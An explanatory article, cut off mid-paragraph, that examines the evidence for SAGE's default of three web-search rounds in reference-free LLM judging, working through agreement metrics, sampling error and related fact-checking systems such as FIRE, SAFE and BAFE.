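# How many times should an AI judge search for evidence before giving its verdict?

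## What does an evaluator do in one round of searching?

Developers need to know how often their language models answer correctly, but the models produce far more answers than people can check by hand, so a second language model does much of the checking. This second model, called an LLM judge or an evaluator, reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict. Its job is fairly easy when it also receives a stored correct answer (a reference), because it only has to decide whether the two answers agree. Often there is no usable reference, because nobody has written one for a new question or because the answer to an old question may have changed. Judging without a reference is called reference-free evaluation.

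Some reference-free evaluators search the web before they decide. They write a query, read the results and, in many designs, write another query based on what they found. Each cycle of querying and reading is a retrieval round. Another round may turn up the fact that decides the verdict, but it also takes time, costs money and adds text that may be irrelevant. Developers therefore have to choose a number of rounds or a rule for stopping. The common choice of three rounds comes from a system named SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation).

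### Why the judge needs outside evidence

A model's knowledge ends roughly where its training data end. In an example from *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a model was asked when a pitcher last threw a perfect game, and it named Félix Hernández, in August 2012. That was correct until Domingo Germán threw one in June 2023. A judge whose training data end in 2022 has no grounds to object to the old answer, and its verdict will show no sign of the error. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calls such failures silent.

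Newer models have the same problem, despite their later cutoffs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.1, without search, on statutes that had changed after its training cutoff. It reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, even though many of the questions had only two possible answers, and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models in the study seldom declined to answer and mostly applied the old law with confidence. Although the study tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, a judge without search relies on the same stored knowledge.

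A judge without evidence also tends to approve what it judges. Badshah and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own answers to AmbigQA, a set of often deliberately ambiguous questions, when it graded them without evidence. With SAGE's searches it accepted 64%, close to the score of 0.63 from a word-overlap comparison with the reference answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 90% of the time.

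This lean distorts the judge's scores and inflates those of weak models most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) defines two rates: q₁, the chance that the judge recognises a correct answer, and q₀, the chance that it recognises an incorrect one. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the average score the judge reports is θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, roughly the rates from the programming task, a model that is right 50% of the time scores about 86% and one that is right 90% of the time scores about 94%, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 8.

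Without evidence, a much newer model judged little better than an older one in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). The judges saw only a query and a response, for 200 responses split evenly between good and bad, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini was right 54% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4 was right 56% of the time. Neither figure is clearly distinguishable from chance, though the sample is small and its labels come from how the dataset was built, not from a fresh check of the facts.

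Giving the judge a text to compare the answer with makes a much larger difference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave three judges of very different prices the same claims with and without the source text. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes, rose from 0.565–0.587 without the source to 0.775–0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it. In another of their datasets, one answer stated that the retrieved passages gave no cost for adding a second floor to a house. The answer reads as careful, and a judge that saw only the answer passed it all three times. When the same judge could see the passages, it found a price range per square foot in the first one. An evaluator on the open web would have to find the right source itself, which Kumar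 and colleagues' judges did not have to do.

### One round, step by step

SAGE uses a single language model for four tasks, with separate instructions for each. The model writes queries, summarises the results and reflects on them in a loop, then judges at the end. Badshah and colleagues call each pass through the loop an iteration, which is the same as a retrieval round.

The model starts each round by writing a search query. In the first round, its prompt includes the question but not the answer being tested, so the search doesn't start by assuming the answer is right. From the second round on, the prompt also includes the previous query, the summaries so far and the latest reflection. It then tells the model to search for whatever is still missing, perhaps by adding a date, a place or a synonym to the query.

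The query goes to Serper, a web search service, which returns up to three snippets. A snippet is the short extract of a page that a search engine displays, and each one comes with the page's title and address. The procedure doesn't include opening the pages. The model then summarizes the snippets briefly and neutrally, noting any conflict between them.

Then comes the reflection. The model sets the summary beside the question and the answer under test, and writes down whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves it open, and what is missing. This is where SAGE deals with sufficiency, that is, whether the evidence so far is enough to settle the claim. The instructions rule out a verdict at this stage and ask for free text, so the result is a paragraph, with no score and no yes or no. (The formula for this step includes only the current round's summary. An appendix to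 the paper describes the model as reading the summaries of all rounds so far.)

Last, the system appends the query, the summary and the reflection to a memory that covers this one answer. The memory is append-only: later rounds can add to it but cannot delete or correct anything, and a mistaken summary from round one is still there at the verdict. With a budget of N rounds, the whole procedure is:

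```
memory = empty
for i = 1 to N:
    query      = write_query(question, memory)
    snippets   = search(query)                  # up to 3
    summary    = summarise(snippets)
    reflection = reflect(question, answer, summary)
    append (query, summary, reflection) to memory
verdict, rationale = judge(question, answer, memory)
```

The judge runs once, after the loop. It reads the question, the answer and an evidence packet containing all the summaries and reflections. The packet doesn't include the raw snippets, so if a summary leaves out a date, the judge never sees that date.

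The judge gives a verdict of True or False with a short explanation. The instructions tell it to follow the evidence when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is inconclusive, the judge may still answer True if it is confident and its own knowledge supports the answer. Otherwise, it should answer False or state that the information is insufficient. But the decision field accepts only True or False, so SAGE has no separate "not enough information" verdict. The fallback also lets the judge's own knowledge, which may be outdated, influence the final verdict.

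### Two rounds on the Burj Khalifa

SAGE first appeared in April 2025 as TALE (Tool-Augmented LLM Evaluation). *TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) illustrates the loop with the question "What is the tallest building in the world?" and the answer that it is the Burj Khalifa in Dubai.

The first query is for the current tallest building, with "2025", "height" and "location" as extra terms. The model then writes a summary from three sources. It lists the Burj Khalifa, at 828 metres, as the tallest completed building as of March 2025, and the Merdeka 118 as the second tallest. In the reflection step, the model judges the answer to be confirmed.

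A person would probably stop after the first round, but SAGE writes a second query about completed buildings versus those under construction, naming the Burj Khalifa and the Jeddah Tower, an unfinished skyscraper in Saudi Arabia. This is sensible to check, since somebody might count an unfinished tower. The illustration then goes straight to the verdict, True. The explanation relies on the March 2025 finding from round one, so the second search had no visible effect on the outcome.

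In another example, a second round finds evidence that the first missed. The question is which of two tennis players was born first, Javier Frana or Sherwood Stewart, and the answer under test is Stewart, with 1957 as his birth year. The first query covers only Frana, and the summary gives his birth date in December 1966 but nothing on Stewart. The judge notes this gap in its reflection, and its second query asks for Stewart's birth date, which several sources put in June 1946. The answer names the right man but gives the wrong birth year, and the verdict is True. In the 2025 version, the judge's explanation credits the 1946 date to "iterations 2 and 3", so a third round ran after the second had already found the date.

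### Four numbers that are easy to mix up

"More searching" can mean more rounds, more queries in each round, more results for each query, or more text for the judge to read. These can vary independently. For example, nine snippets can come from three rounds with three results each, or from a single search with nine results. With three rounds, a later query can use what an earlier one found, as the example of Stewart's birth date required.

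What the judge reads depends as much on how the system processes the search results as on how many there are. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the judge first tries to decide from its own knowledge. If it is too unsure, the system searches once, using the question as the query, and pastes the raw results into the judge's instructions.

| | SAGE, default setting | *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* |
|---|---|---|
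| Rounds per answer | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Queries per round | 1 | 1 |
| Results per query | up to 3 | a set number, k |
| Evidence the judge reads | 3 summaries and 3 reflections | titles, snippets and addresses as they came |

If SAGE ran for one round with k set to three, the two systems could match in the first three rows, but their judges would still read different packets. A finding about the number of rounds in one system may therefore not apply to another.

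The first row also doesn't show who or what decides the number of rounds, which differs between systems. SAGE has a fixed budget, meaning the developer sets N in advance and the system runs N rounds on every answer. With adaptive stopping, the system instead decides after each round whether to search again. SAGE's loop contains no such test, although captions in both versions of the paper can give that impression because they describe the reflection as triggering a new query when the evidence falls short. The reflection changes the content of the next query but doesn't affect whether there is one. Badshah and colleagues list adaptive stopping as future work, and other systems already use it.

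Fixing the number of rounds makes the number of language model calls predictable. Each round takes three calls and one web search, and the verdict takes one more call, so N rounds need 3N + 1 calls. The default of three rounds needs ten calls, whether the question is about something famous or obscure.

### Measuring whether the verdicts are right

Researchers compare search budgets by checking the judge's verdicts against labels they trust more. In the SAGE experiments, these labels are either the majority vote of three human annotators or the verdicts of GPT-4 when it is given the reference answer. Researchers commonly use three measures of agreement.

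Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels. It differs from the score a judge awards, which is the share of answers it accepts. GPT-3.5 accepted 81% of its own answers, but that score doesn't show whether it accepted the right ones.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for two classes, correct and incorrect answers, so both classes count equally even if one is rare. For each class, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right, and recall is the share of answers in that class that the judge labels correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

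Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and humans labeled independently, each using the labels at their usual rates. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose humans mark 80 of 100 answers correct and 20 incorrect. Judge A accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers but also 15 of the 20 incorrect ones. It agrees with the humans on 76 + 5 = 81 answers, so Pₒ is 0.81. Judge A says "correct" 91 times and the humans 80 times, so by chance both would say "correct" on 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.728 of the answers and "incorrect" on 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.018. That makes Pₑ 0.746, and κ = (0.81 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = 0.25. Judge B, which is stricter, accepts 65 of the 80 correct answers and 4 of the 20 incorrect ones, so it also agrees with the humans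 on 65 + 16 = 81 answers.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Incorrect answers rejected | 5 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.25 | 0.51 |

Accuracy cannot tell these judges apart, although A misses three-quarters of the errors and B catches four-fifths of them.

Kappa can change with the share of answers that are correct, even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Take a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones. Its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are correct, but 0.43 if 95% are. Statisticians call this kind of result the kappa paradox, and it is why Badshah and colleagues report macro-F1 alongside kappa. Macro-F1 is also affected, falling from 0.90 to 0.71 in this example. Both measures are more reliable for comparing two budgets on the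 same set of answers than for comparing different datasets or different models' answers.

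## Where does the figure of three rounds come from?

Badshah and colleagues chose three rounds after running SAGE with different numbers of rounds and comparing its verdicts with human labels. Agreement was much higher with three rounds than with one. It dipped at two rounds and fell at four, so three looks like a peak. The evidence that three rounds beat one is strong on one of the two datasets and weak on the other, and the evidence for a peak is even weaker.

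### The experiment

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, both wrote the answers and judged them. Badshah and colleagues shorten its name to "GPT-4o" in their results, so readers can easily mistake it for the larger model of that name. They ran it at temperature 0, the setting at which a model's output varies least from run to run.

Badshah and colleagues drew 300 questions at random from each of two datasets, AmbigQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one source, like the question about the two tennis players. The three human annotators, all graduate researchers, marked every answer true or false, using the datasets' reference answers as their main guide. They labelled 1,800 answers, 600 from each of three models, but the experiment on rounds uses only the 600 that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The annotators agreed on 97% to 98% of the answers, so the labels are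 fairly dependable.

Badshah and colleagues give kappa values for four set-ups. In the first, the judge sees only the question and the answer. In the second, called single-pass, the system searches once and passes the top three snippets directly to the judge. The third, SAGE-1, runs one full round of SAGE, and the fourth, SAGE-3, runs the default three.

| | AmbigQA: kappa | AmbigQA: wrong verdicts in 300 | HotpotQA: kappa | HotpotQA: wrong verdicts in 300 |
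|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | about 93 | 0.38 | about 93 |
| One plain search | 0.65 | about 52 | 0.58 | about 63 |
| SAGE-1 | 0.74 | about 39 | 0.64 | about 54 |
| SAGE-3 | 0.91 | about 13 | 0.70 | about 45 |

The counts of wrong verdicts are estimates that assume the humans marked half of the answers correct. Chance agreement is then 0.5 however often the judge marks an answer correct, so κ = 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is the observed agreement. The number of disagreements in 300 answers is therefore 150 × (1 − κ). The assumption seems roughly right, since SAGE accepted 59% of these answers on AmbigQA and 48% on HotpotQA.

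The 0.91 is also SAGE's best case. With the same judge and three rounds, macro-F1 on AmbigQA was 0.96 for GPT-4o-mini's own answers, but 0.90 for GPT-3.5's answers and 0.87 for Gemini 1.5 Pro's. A developer who uses three rounds to judge another model's answers will probably get a score below 0.91.

### What produces the gain

The first search raises kappa the most, by 0.27 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on HotpotQA. That is about half of the total improvement on AmbigQA and more than 60% on HotpotQA. Moving from a plain search to SAGE-1 adds another 0.09 on AmbigQA and 0.06 on HotpotQA, and the two further rounds together add 0.17 and 0.06.

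Some of this improvement could come from extra computation, because SAGE-3 calls the model ten times per answer and the judge without search calls it once. To check this, Badshah and colleagues (2025) had the judge give ten verdicts on each answer without searching, at a higher temperature so that the verdicts could differ, and took the majority. Kappa was 0.52 on AmbigQA and 0.49 on HotpotQA. A vote among three different models, also without search, reached 0.61 and 0.53. Both methods beat a single verdict without search, but neither matched one plain search, which needs only one model call. Extra computation therefore explains only part of the improvement.

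The difference between a plain search and SAGE-1 is harder to interpret. Badshah and colleagues credit the reflection, which they think stops the judge from accepting an answer when the search results are off topic. That is plausible, but SAGE-1 also adds a summary and seems to use a better query. The plain search appears to use the question as its query, since its only model call produces the verdict.

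The wording of queries matters a good deal, at least on AmbigQA. When Badshah and colleagues removed SAGE's query-writing step and searched with the original question, macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA and from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA. If half of the answers are correct and the judge errs equally often in both directions, a macro-F1 of 0.84 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68, barely above the 0.65 of a plain search. Much of SAGE's advantage on ambiguous questions may therefore come from using search queries that are more precise than the original question. Reflection also contributes to those queries in later rounds.

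The last step, from one round to three, also changes several things at once. SAGE-3 fetches up to nine results where SAGE-1 fetches up to three, and its judge reads three summaries and three reflections. The experiment doesn't include the natural comparison, a single round with nine results. If that matched SAGE-3, the benefit would come from having more results, and a developer could get it without waiting for one search to finish before starting the next. If SAGE-3 still did better, the extra benefit would come from the later queries. Without that comparison, the 0.17 on AmbigQA measures only the combined effect of all the changes.

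Repeated searching helped much less on HotpotQA, which is a little surprising because its questions are the ones that need facts from several places. GPT-4o-mini still gave about 45 wrong verdicts there after three rounds, only nine fewer than after one.

### The same test with other search engines

In the 2026 version of their work, Badshah and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other search services, Brave and Tavily, instead of Serper. They kept everything else the same.

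| Dataset and search engine | One plain search | SAGE-1 | SAGE-3 | Gain from rounds two and three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Serper | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| AmbigQA, Brave | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| AmbigQA, Tavily | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA, Serper | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| HotpotQA, Brave | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| HotpotQA, Tavily | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

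Three rounds beat one in all six rows, so the advantage isn't specific to Serper. But the rows aren't fully independent, because they use the same 600 answers and the same judge. If the HotpotQA sample happened to contain a few questions that suit a longer search, three rounds would do better with all three engines.

The table also suggests that other changes can help more than extra rounds. On AmbigQA, one round with Serper (0.74) did slightly better than three rounds with Tavily (0.70), so a developer with a poor search engine might gain more by replacing it than by searching with it again. On HotpotQA, a plain Tavily search was no better than no search (0.36 against 0.38), while a full SAGE round with the same engine raised kappa to 0.62. The query, summary and reflection steps improved kappa there far more than the two later rounds did.

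These repeated runs support the claim that three rounds are better than one, but none of them used two or four rounds, so they don't test whether agreement peaks at three.

### The dip at two rounds and the fall at four

The evidence for a peak at three rounds comes from a single chart of judge performance against the number of rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Badshah and colleagues discuss its shape in two sentences, where they give no kappa values for two or four rounds. They call the dip at two rounds small but don't say how large the fall at four is. Elsewhere in the paper they write, more mildly, that gains "plateau and occasionally degrade" after three rounds. A plateau and a decline would lead to different advice, because on a plateau a fourth round wastes money but does no harm.

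They explain the dip by occasional off-topic queries in the second round, which the third round usually corrects. This explanation does not fit well with the kappa values on AmbigQA. If the second round lowered kappa slightly from 0.74, the third round must have added more than 0.17, which means it corrected at least 26 more verdicts than it made wrong. A few off-topic queries in the second round would not leave that many verdicts to correct. And in the tennis example, the second round found the missing birth date. The pattern may have an unidentified cause, or the chart and the kappa values may not describe quite the same thing.

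Badshah and colleagues stated their explanation for the fall at four rounds more confidently over time. In April 2025, they wrote that the fall was "likely" due to too many sources, a longer context and potential confusion of the model. In the 2026 version, they dropped "likely" and the mention of confusion, and wrote that the decline "is driven by an overabundance of sources", which lengthens the context and brings in redundant or irrelevant evidence.

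No new experiment accounts for the change. The 2026 version adds the comparison of search engines, which stops at three rounds. The appendices report tests with different prompt wording and a smaller judge, but none that varies the amount of evidence while holding the number of rounds constant. Badshah and colleagues also labeled a sample of search queries by hand as on-topic or off-topic, but only for the first three rounds. To test their explanation, they could have padded the evidence from three rounds with irrelevant text until it was as long as the evidence from four, and checked whether agreement fell by the same amount. Until someone runs such a test on SAGE, it is more accurate to call the explanation "likely", as the first version did.

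### How much could be chance

Another sample of 300 questions would have given somewhat different kappa values, and the standard error estimates how different. A simple approximation is

SE(κ) ≈ √(Pₒ(1 − Pₒ) / n) / (1 − Pₑ)

where n is the number of answers. The annotators labelled all 300 answers in each set, so n is 300. With evenly split labels, Pₑ is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.91 means that Pₒ is 0.955. The standard error is then √(0.955 × 0.045 / 300) / 0.5, or about 0.024, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.86 to 0.96.

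In these conditions a single verdict changes kappa by 0.0067, so a fall of 0.02 is a difference of three verdicts out of 300. If the kappas for two budgets each had a standard error of 0.024 and came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.034. Kappa would then have to fall by nearly 0.07, or ten verdicts, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The same arithmetic gives different answers on the two datasets for the gain from one round to three. On AmbigQA the gain of 0.17 is 3.7 times its standard error of 0.046, so chance is a very poor explanation. On HotpotQA the gain of 0.06 is about equal to its standard error of 0.061, so the result is compatible with no benefit from the second and third rounds.

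This test is too cautious, though, because it treats the verdicts from the two budgets as if they were about different questions. The questions were the same, and one that is easy with three rounds is usually easy with four. McNemar's test takes this into account by comparing the verdicts in pairs. It ignores every answer that gets the same verdict with both budgets and counts only repairs, where the extra round corrects a wrong verdict, and damages, where it makes a right verdict wrong. If the extra round made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a damage.

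Suppose three rounds give 13 wrong verdicts and four rounds give 19, so that kappa falls from 0.91 to 0.87. The two kappa values are the same in both of the following cases, but the evidence is not:

| | Repairs | Damages | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth round changes 6 verdicts | 0 | 6 | 3% |
| Fourth round changes 26 verdicts | 10 | 16 | 33% |

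In the first case, the fourth round only makes verdicts worse, and a developer would have good reason to avoid it. In the second, it changes many verdicts in both directions, and the net loss of six could easily be luck. Badshah and colleagues report how well the verdicts at each budget agree with the humans' overall, but not how many verdicts were corrected or spoiled between one budget and the next, so we can't tell from their results which case applies. The same is true of the nine-verdict difference between one round and three on HotpotQA.

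They did check two other kinds of variation. When they ran SAGE again with the same prompts, they got the same scores, so randomness in the model's output is probably not a large problem. Changing the prompts had more effect. On AmbigQA, kappa was 0.882 with no worked examples in the prompts, 0.914 with the usual one and 0.920 with three. That range of almost 0.04 corresponds to about six verdicts, as large as the fall in the invented example above. On HotpotQA, the range was 0.672 to 0.706. All of these runs used three rounds, so a different prompt might change the best number of rounds as well as the score.

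### How Badshah and colleagues chose three

Badshah and colleagues write that they fixed the number of rounds at three "empirically", because performance stopped improving after that. They seem to have chosen it using the same questions as their main results. They describe one sample of 300 questions per dataset and mention no separate sample for choosing settings, and the kappa values for SAGE-3 in the experiment on rounds are the same as those in the main results for GPT-4o-mini judging itself.

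Choosing a setting on the same data that supply the final score tends to inflate that score, because luck partly determines which setting scores highest. The effect is probably small here. If three and four rounds were equally good and each kappa had an independent standard error of 0.024, picking the higher of the two would overstate the true value by about 0.013 on average, and by less if both settings were tested on the same questions. That is much smaller than the gain of 0.17 on AmbigQA. Reusing the data matters more for the claim that three is the best number, because the data that suggested three cannot also serve as an independent check on it.

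A proper check would need more answers than the experiment used. Suppose a fourth round lowers accuracy by two percentage points, as in the example, and changes about 9% of verdicts. A paired comparison would then need about 1,700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Badshah and colleagues already have human labels for 1,800 answers. Many of these are different models' answers to the same question, so they provide somewhat less information than 1,800 unrelated answers would. But judging all of them with both three and four rounds would cost well under a cent per answer and give a much better idea of whether the fourth round lowers accuracy.

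## What happened when other fact-checkers searched more?

Searching more had mixed results in other fact-checking systems. One improved with up to three rounds of searching and then levelled off. Another rejected more true claims when its instructions required it to search. A third became more accurate with a second round on one dataset but not on another. Few of these tests changed only the number of rounds.

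A fact-checker decides whether a claim is true. SAGE does almost the same thing, since a question and its answer together make a claim. Many fact-checkers first split a long text into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each.

### A second system that levels off at three

The result most like SAGE's comes from a browser extension for checking news. *Verify as You Go* (Sallami and Aïmeur, 2026) describes its engine, FakeCheckRAG, which uses GPT-4. In each round, the engine fetches ten search results, drops any from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable, and labels each remaining source as supporting, refuting or unrelated to the claim. GPT-4 then combines the labels into a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the verdict is "not enough information" or the score is below 50, the system writes a new query and searches again.

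Sallami and Aïmeur varied the number of rounds from one to six. On 744 news items from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website, F1 rose from about 0.78 with one round to about 0.85 with three. On LIAR, a larger set of political claims, it rose from about 0.81 to 0.87. Further rounds barely raised F1 on either dataset, but Sallami and Aïmeur report no drop. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of question-answering agents in which accuracy also levelled off after about three searches.

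FakeCheckRAG's plateau is partly a result of its design. In normal use, it stops searching once it has a confident verdict. If the same rule applied in this test, each extra round affected only the claims that were still unsettled, which were fewer each time. With a fixed budget like SAGE's, a fourth round can also spoil a verdict that was already right. The FakeCheckRAG test gives little information about that risk.

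Some of the improvement may also come from finding a fact-checker's published verdict. Both datasets contain claims that PolitiFact has already checked, and the list of unreliable sites would not exclude PolitiFact. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested a different system on claims from PolitiFact, and PolitiFact was by far that system's most frequent source. Each later round of searching is another chance to find the published verdict, but an evaluator checking a new answer would have no such verdict to find.

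### Telling a checker to search

The system FIRE (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets a model either give a verdict or write a search query, depending on how confident it is, so it may not search at all. The researchers worried that the model might be too confident, so they also tried instructions that required at least one search or at least two. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 631 claims from the Factcheck-Bench dataset, of which 472 were true and 159 false.

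| | No requirement | At least one search | At least two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost for all claims | $0.44 | $0.83 | $0.87 |
| F1 on true claims | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| F1 on false claims | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| True claims accepted | 84% (about 396) | 81% (about 382) | 79% (about 373) |
| False claims rejected | 74% (about 118) | 78% (about 124) | 77% (about 122) |
| Wrong verdicts in 631 | about 117 | about 125 | about 136 |

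The requirement made the checker stricter. With "at least two", it rejected about 23 more true claims than with no requirement, and caught only about four more false ones.

The increase in rejected true claims is probably not due to chance. If the two instructions led the model to reject unrelated sets of true claims, about 143 verdicts would differ, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 5% of the time. In practice, the same difficult claims tend to be rejected under both instructions, so fewer verdicts differ and chance is a weaker explanation. The net rise of 19 wrong verdicts across all 631 claims is less certain. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if fewer than about 95 verdicts changed, and the published totals don't show how many did.

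The model may also have done little extra searching. Xie and colleagues paid about $0.00105 per search, so the three bills correspond to roughly 0.7, 1.3 and 1.3 searches per claim. Two searches for every claim would have cost at least $1.33. The requirement was only stated in the prompt, and the model evidently did not follow it for many claims. The test therefore mostly compares about one search with slightly less than one, and has little bearing on whether a third or fourth round helps.

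The last column is especially hard to explain by extra evidence. Going from "at least one" to "at least two" added only about 40 searches in total, but about 11 wrong verdicts. To cause all of those errors, the extra searches would have had to change more than a quarter of the verdicts they were used for from right to wrong. The change in the prompt's wording, or ordinary variation between runs, could account for some of the difference.

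Xie and colleagues suggest that most atomic claims are simple and that additional searches add noise. The direction of the checker's existing errors probably matters too. Without evidence, GPT-3.5 accepted too many of its own answers in the SAGE experiments, so stricter verdicts were often better. FIRE already accepted too few claims. With no requirement, it accepted about 69% of them, although 75% were true. More evidence can lead such a checker to reject even more true claims if it treats small differences in wording as contradictions. In one case from another dataset, a model rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called it the "Word-Cross Puzzle".

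### One web query against five

SAFE, another fact-checker from 2024, runs the same number of searches on every claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. SAFE splits a response into atomic facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with a title. It drops facts it classifies as irrelevant to the original request. For each remaining fact, it runs five Google searches, writing a query and taking the top three snippets each time, before deciding whether the evidence supports the fact. The judge can therefore receive up to 15 snippets, many of which may be duplicates.

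Xie and colleagues ran SAFE and FIRE with the same model, GPT-4o, on 559 claims from three datasets. Judging by the search bills, SAFE made about five searches per claim and FIRE made about one. The table shows macro-F1, calculated by averaging the published F1 scores for true and false claims.

| | Searches per claim | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | about 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
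| FIRE | about 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| FIRE with search switched off | 0 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Five searches had no consistent advantage over one. But GPT-4o did just as well with no search on FELM-WK and BingCheck, probably because it already knew most of the facts, and such claims are a poor test of whether more searches help. The first search clearly seemed to help only on FacTool-QA, where SAFE's larger budget came with a further gain of just 0.02.

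Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with their own system, BAFE, which searches the web at most once per fact. BAFE first checks the fact against a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the fact, BAFE rewrites it, runs a Google search and checks it again. The test used 786 atomic facts from 18 biographies written by three language models. Three annotators with full internet access labelled every fact, and the majority label counted as correct.

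BAFE agreed with the annotators on 702 facts (89.31%) and SAFE on 664 (84.48%). If the facts were independent, that gap of 38 would be about 2.8 times its standard error. But the facts come from only 18 biographies, and facts about the same person are likely to be similarly difficult, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the facts were independent.

Even if the gap is real, it may have little to do with the number of queries, because the systems differ in several other ways:

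- BAFE checks Wikipedia first and can accept a fact without any web search.
- Its web search returns five results instead of three, and the judge sees page titles as well as snippets.
- It removes notes such as "Missing: career plays", which Google adds when a page lacks some of the search terms.
- A LLaMA model does the Wikipedia check and GPT-4o-mini does the web check, so the choice of models may also affect the result.

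An example from Zhao and colleagues shows how much Wikipedia can matter. SAFE and BAFE checked whether the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. SAFE's snippets described him as an actor, comedian and theatre director but did not mention the plays, and SAFE wrongly rejected the claim. BAFE read about his stage career on Wikipedia and accepted it. A single Google query might not have corrected SAFE's mistake.

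Wikipedia is also unusually well suited to biographies. On political claims, Tian and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 system scored a macro-F1 of about 50% when it searched Wikipedia and 60% when it searched the open web. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of SAFE's deficit to repeated and distracting results. In one example they give, about the film *City of God*, its searches kept returning the same snippets. Measuring the effect of the extra queries would require running SAFE itself with one query and with five on the same facts.

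### A second round for unsettled claims

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested a second round with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They used 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims from fact-checking websites, and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The system searched a fixed collection of documents with TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight.

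The one-round version gave the model the top three passages and asked for a verdict. In the two-round version, the model could ask for another search instead of answering, and it did so for 16 AVeriTeC claims and 17 ClimateCheck claims. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on AVeriTeC and fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on ClimateCheck. In numbers of claims, the changes are small:

| Right verdicts | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
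|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 51 | 38 |
| One round | 24 | 33 |
| Up to two rounds | 30 | 31 |
| Evidence chosen by human annotators | 55 | 39 |

The gain of six could be real. If all the changes fell among the 16 claims that had a second round, the possibilities range from six verdicts corrected and none made wrong to eleven corrected and five made wrong. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time in the first case and 21% in the second. The loss of two on ClimateCheck is too small to interpret, because it amounts to 3.6 percentage points and Usmanova and colleagues treat gaps below about five points as possible label noise.

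The second round also retrieved eight passages, compared with three in the one-round version. A single search with eight passages might have produced the same gain.

The table also shows that the model was right on 51 AVeriTeC claims with no evidence and on only 24 after one round of searching. The second round recovered six of the 27 correct verdicts lost in the first. For this checker, a better search method would help far more than another round with the same one.

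### Follow-up questions against questions written in advance

Few experiments separate the benefit of having more text from the benefit of writing queries that build on earlier results. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) comes closest, with Papelo, a system that entered a fact-checking competition on AVeriTeC claims.

Papelo writes a question about the claim and searches the web for it. GPT-4o picks the best of ten results, and the system tries to open that page and answers the question from a short extract. GPT-4o then either decides whether the claim is true or asks a follow-up question. If it decides before asking five questions, the system rewords the earlier ones and searches again until it has five answers. Malon compared this with a version in which GPT-4o wrote its questions before seeing any results. That version also filled its list up to five, so both searched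 roughly the same amount.

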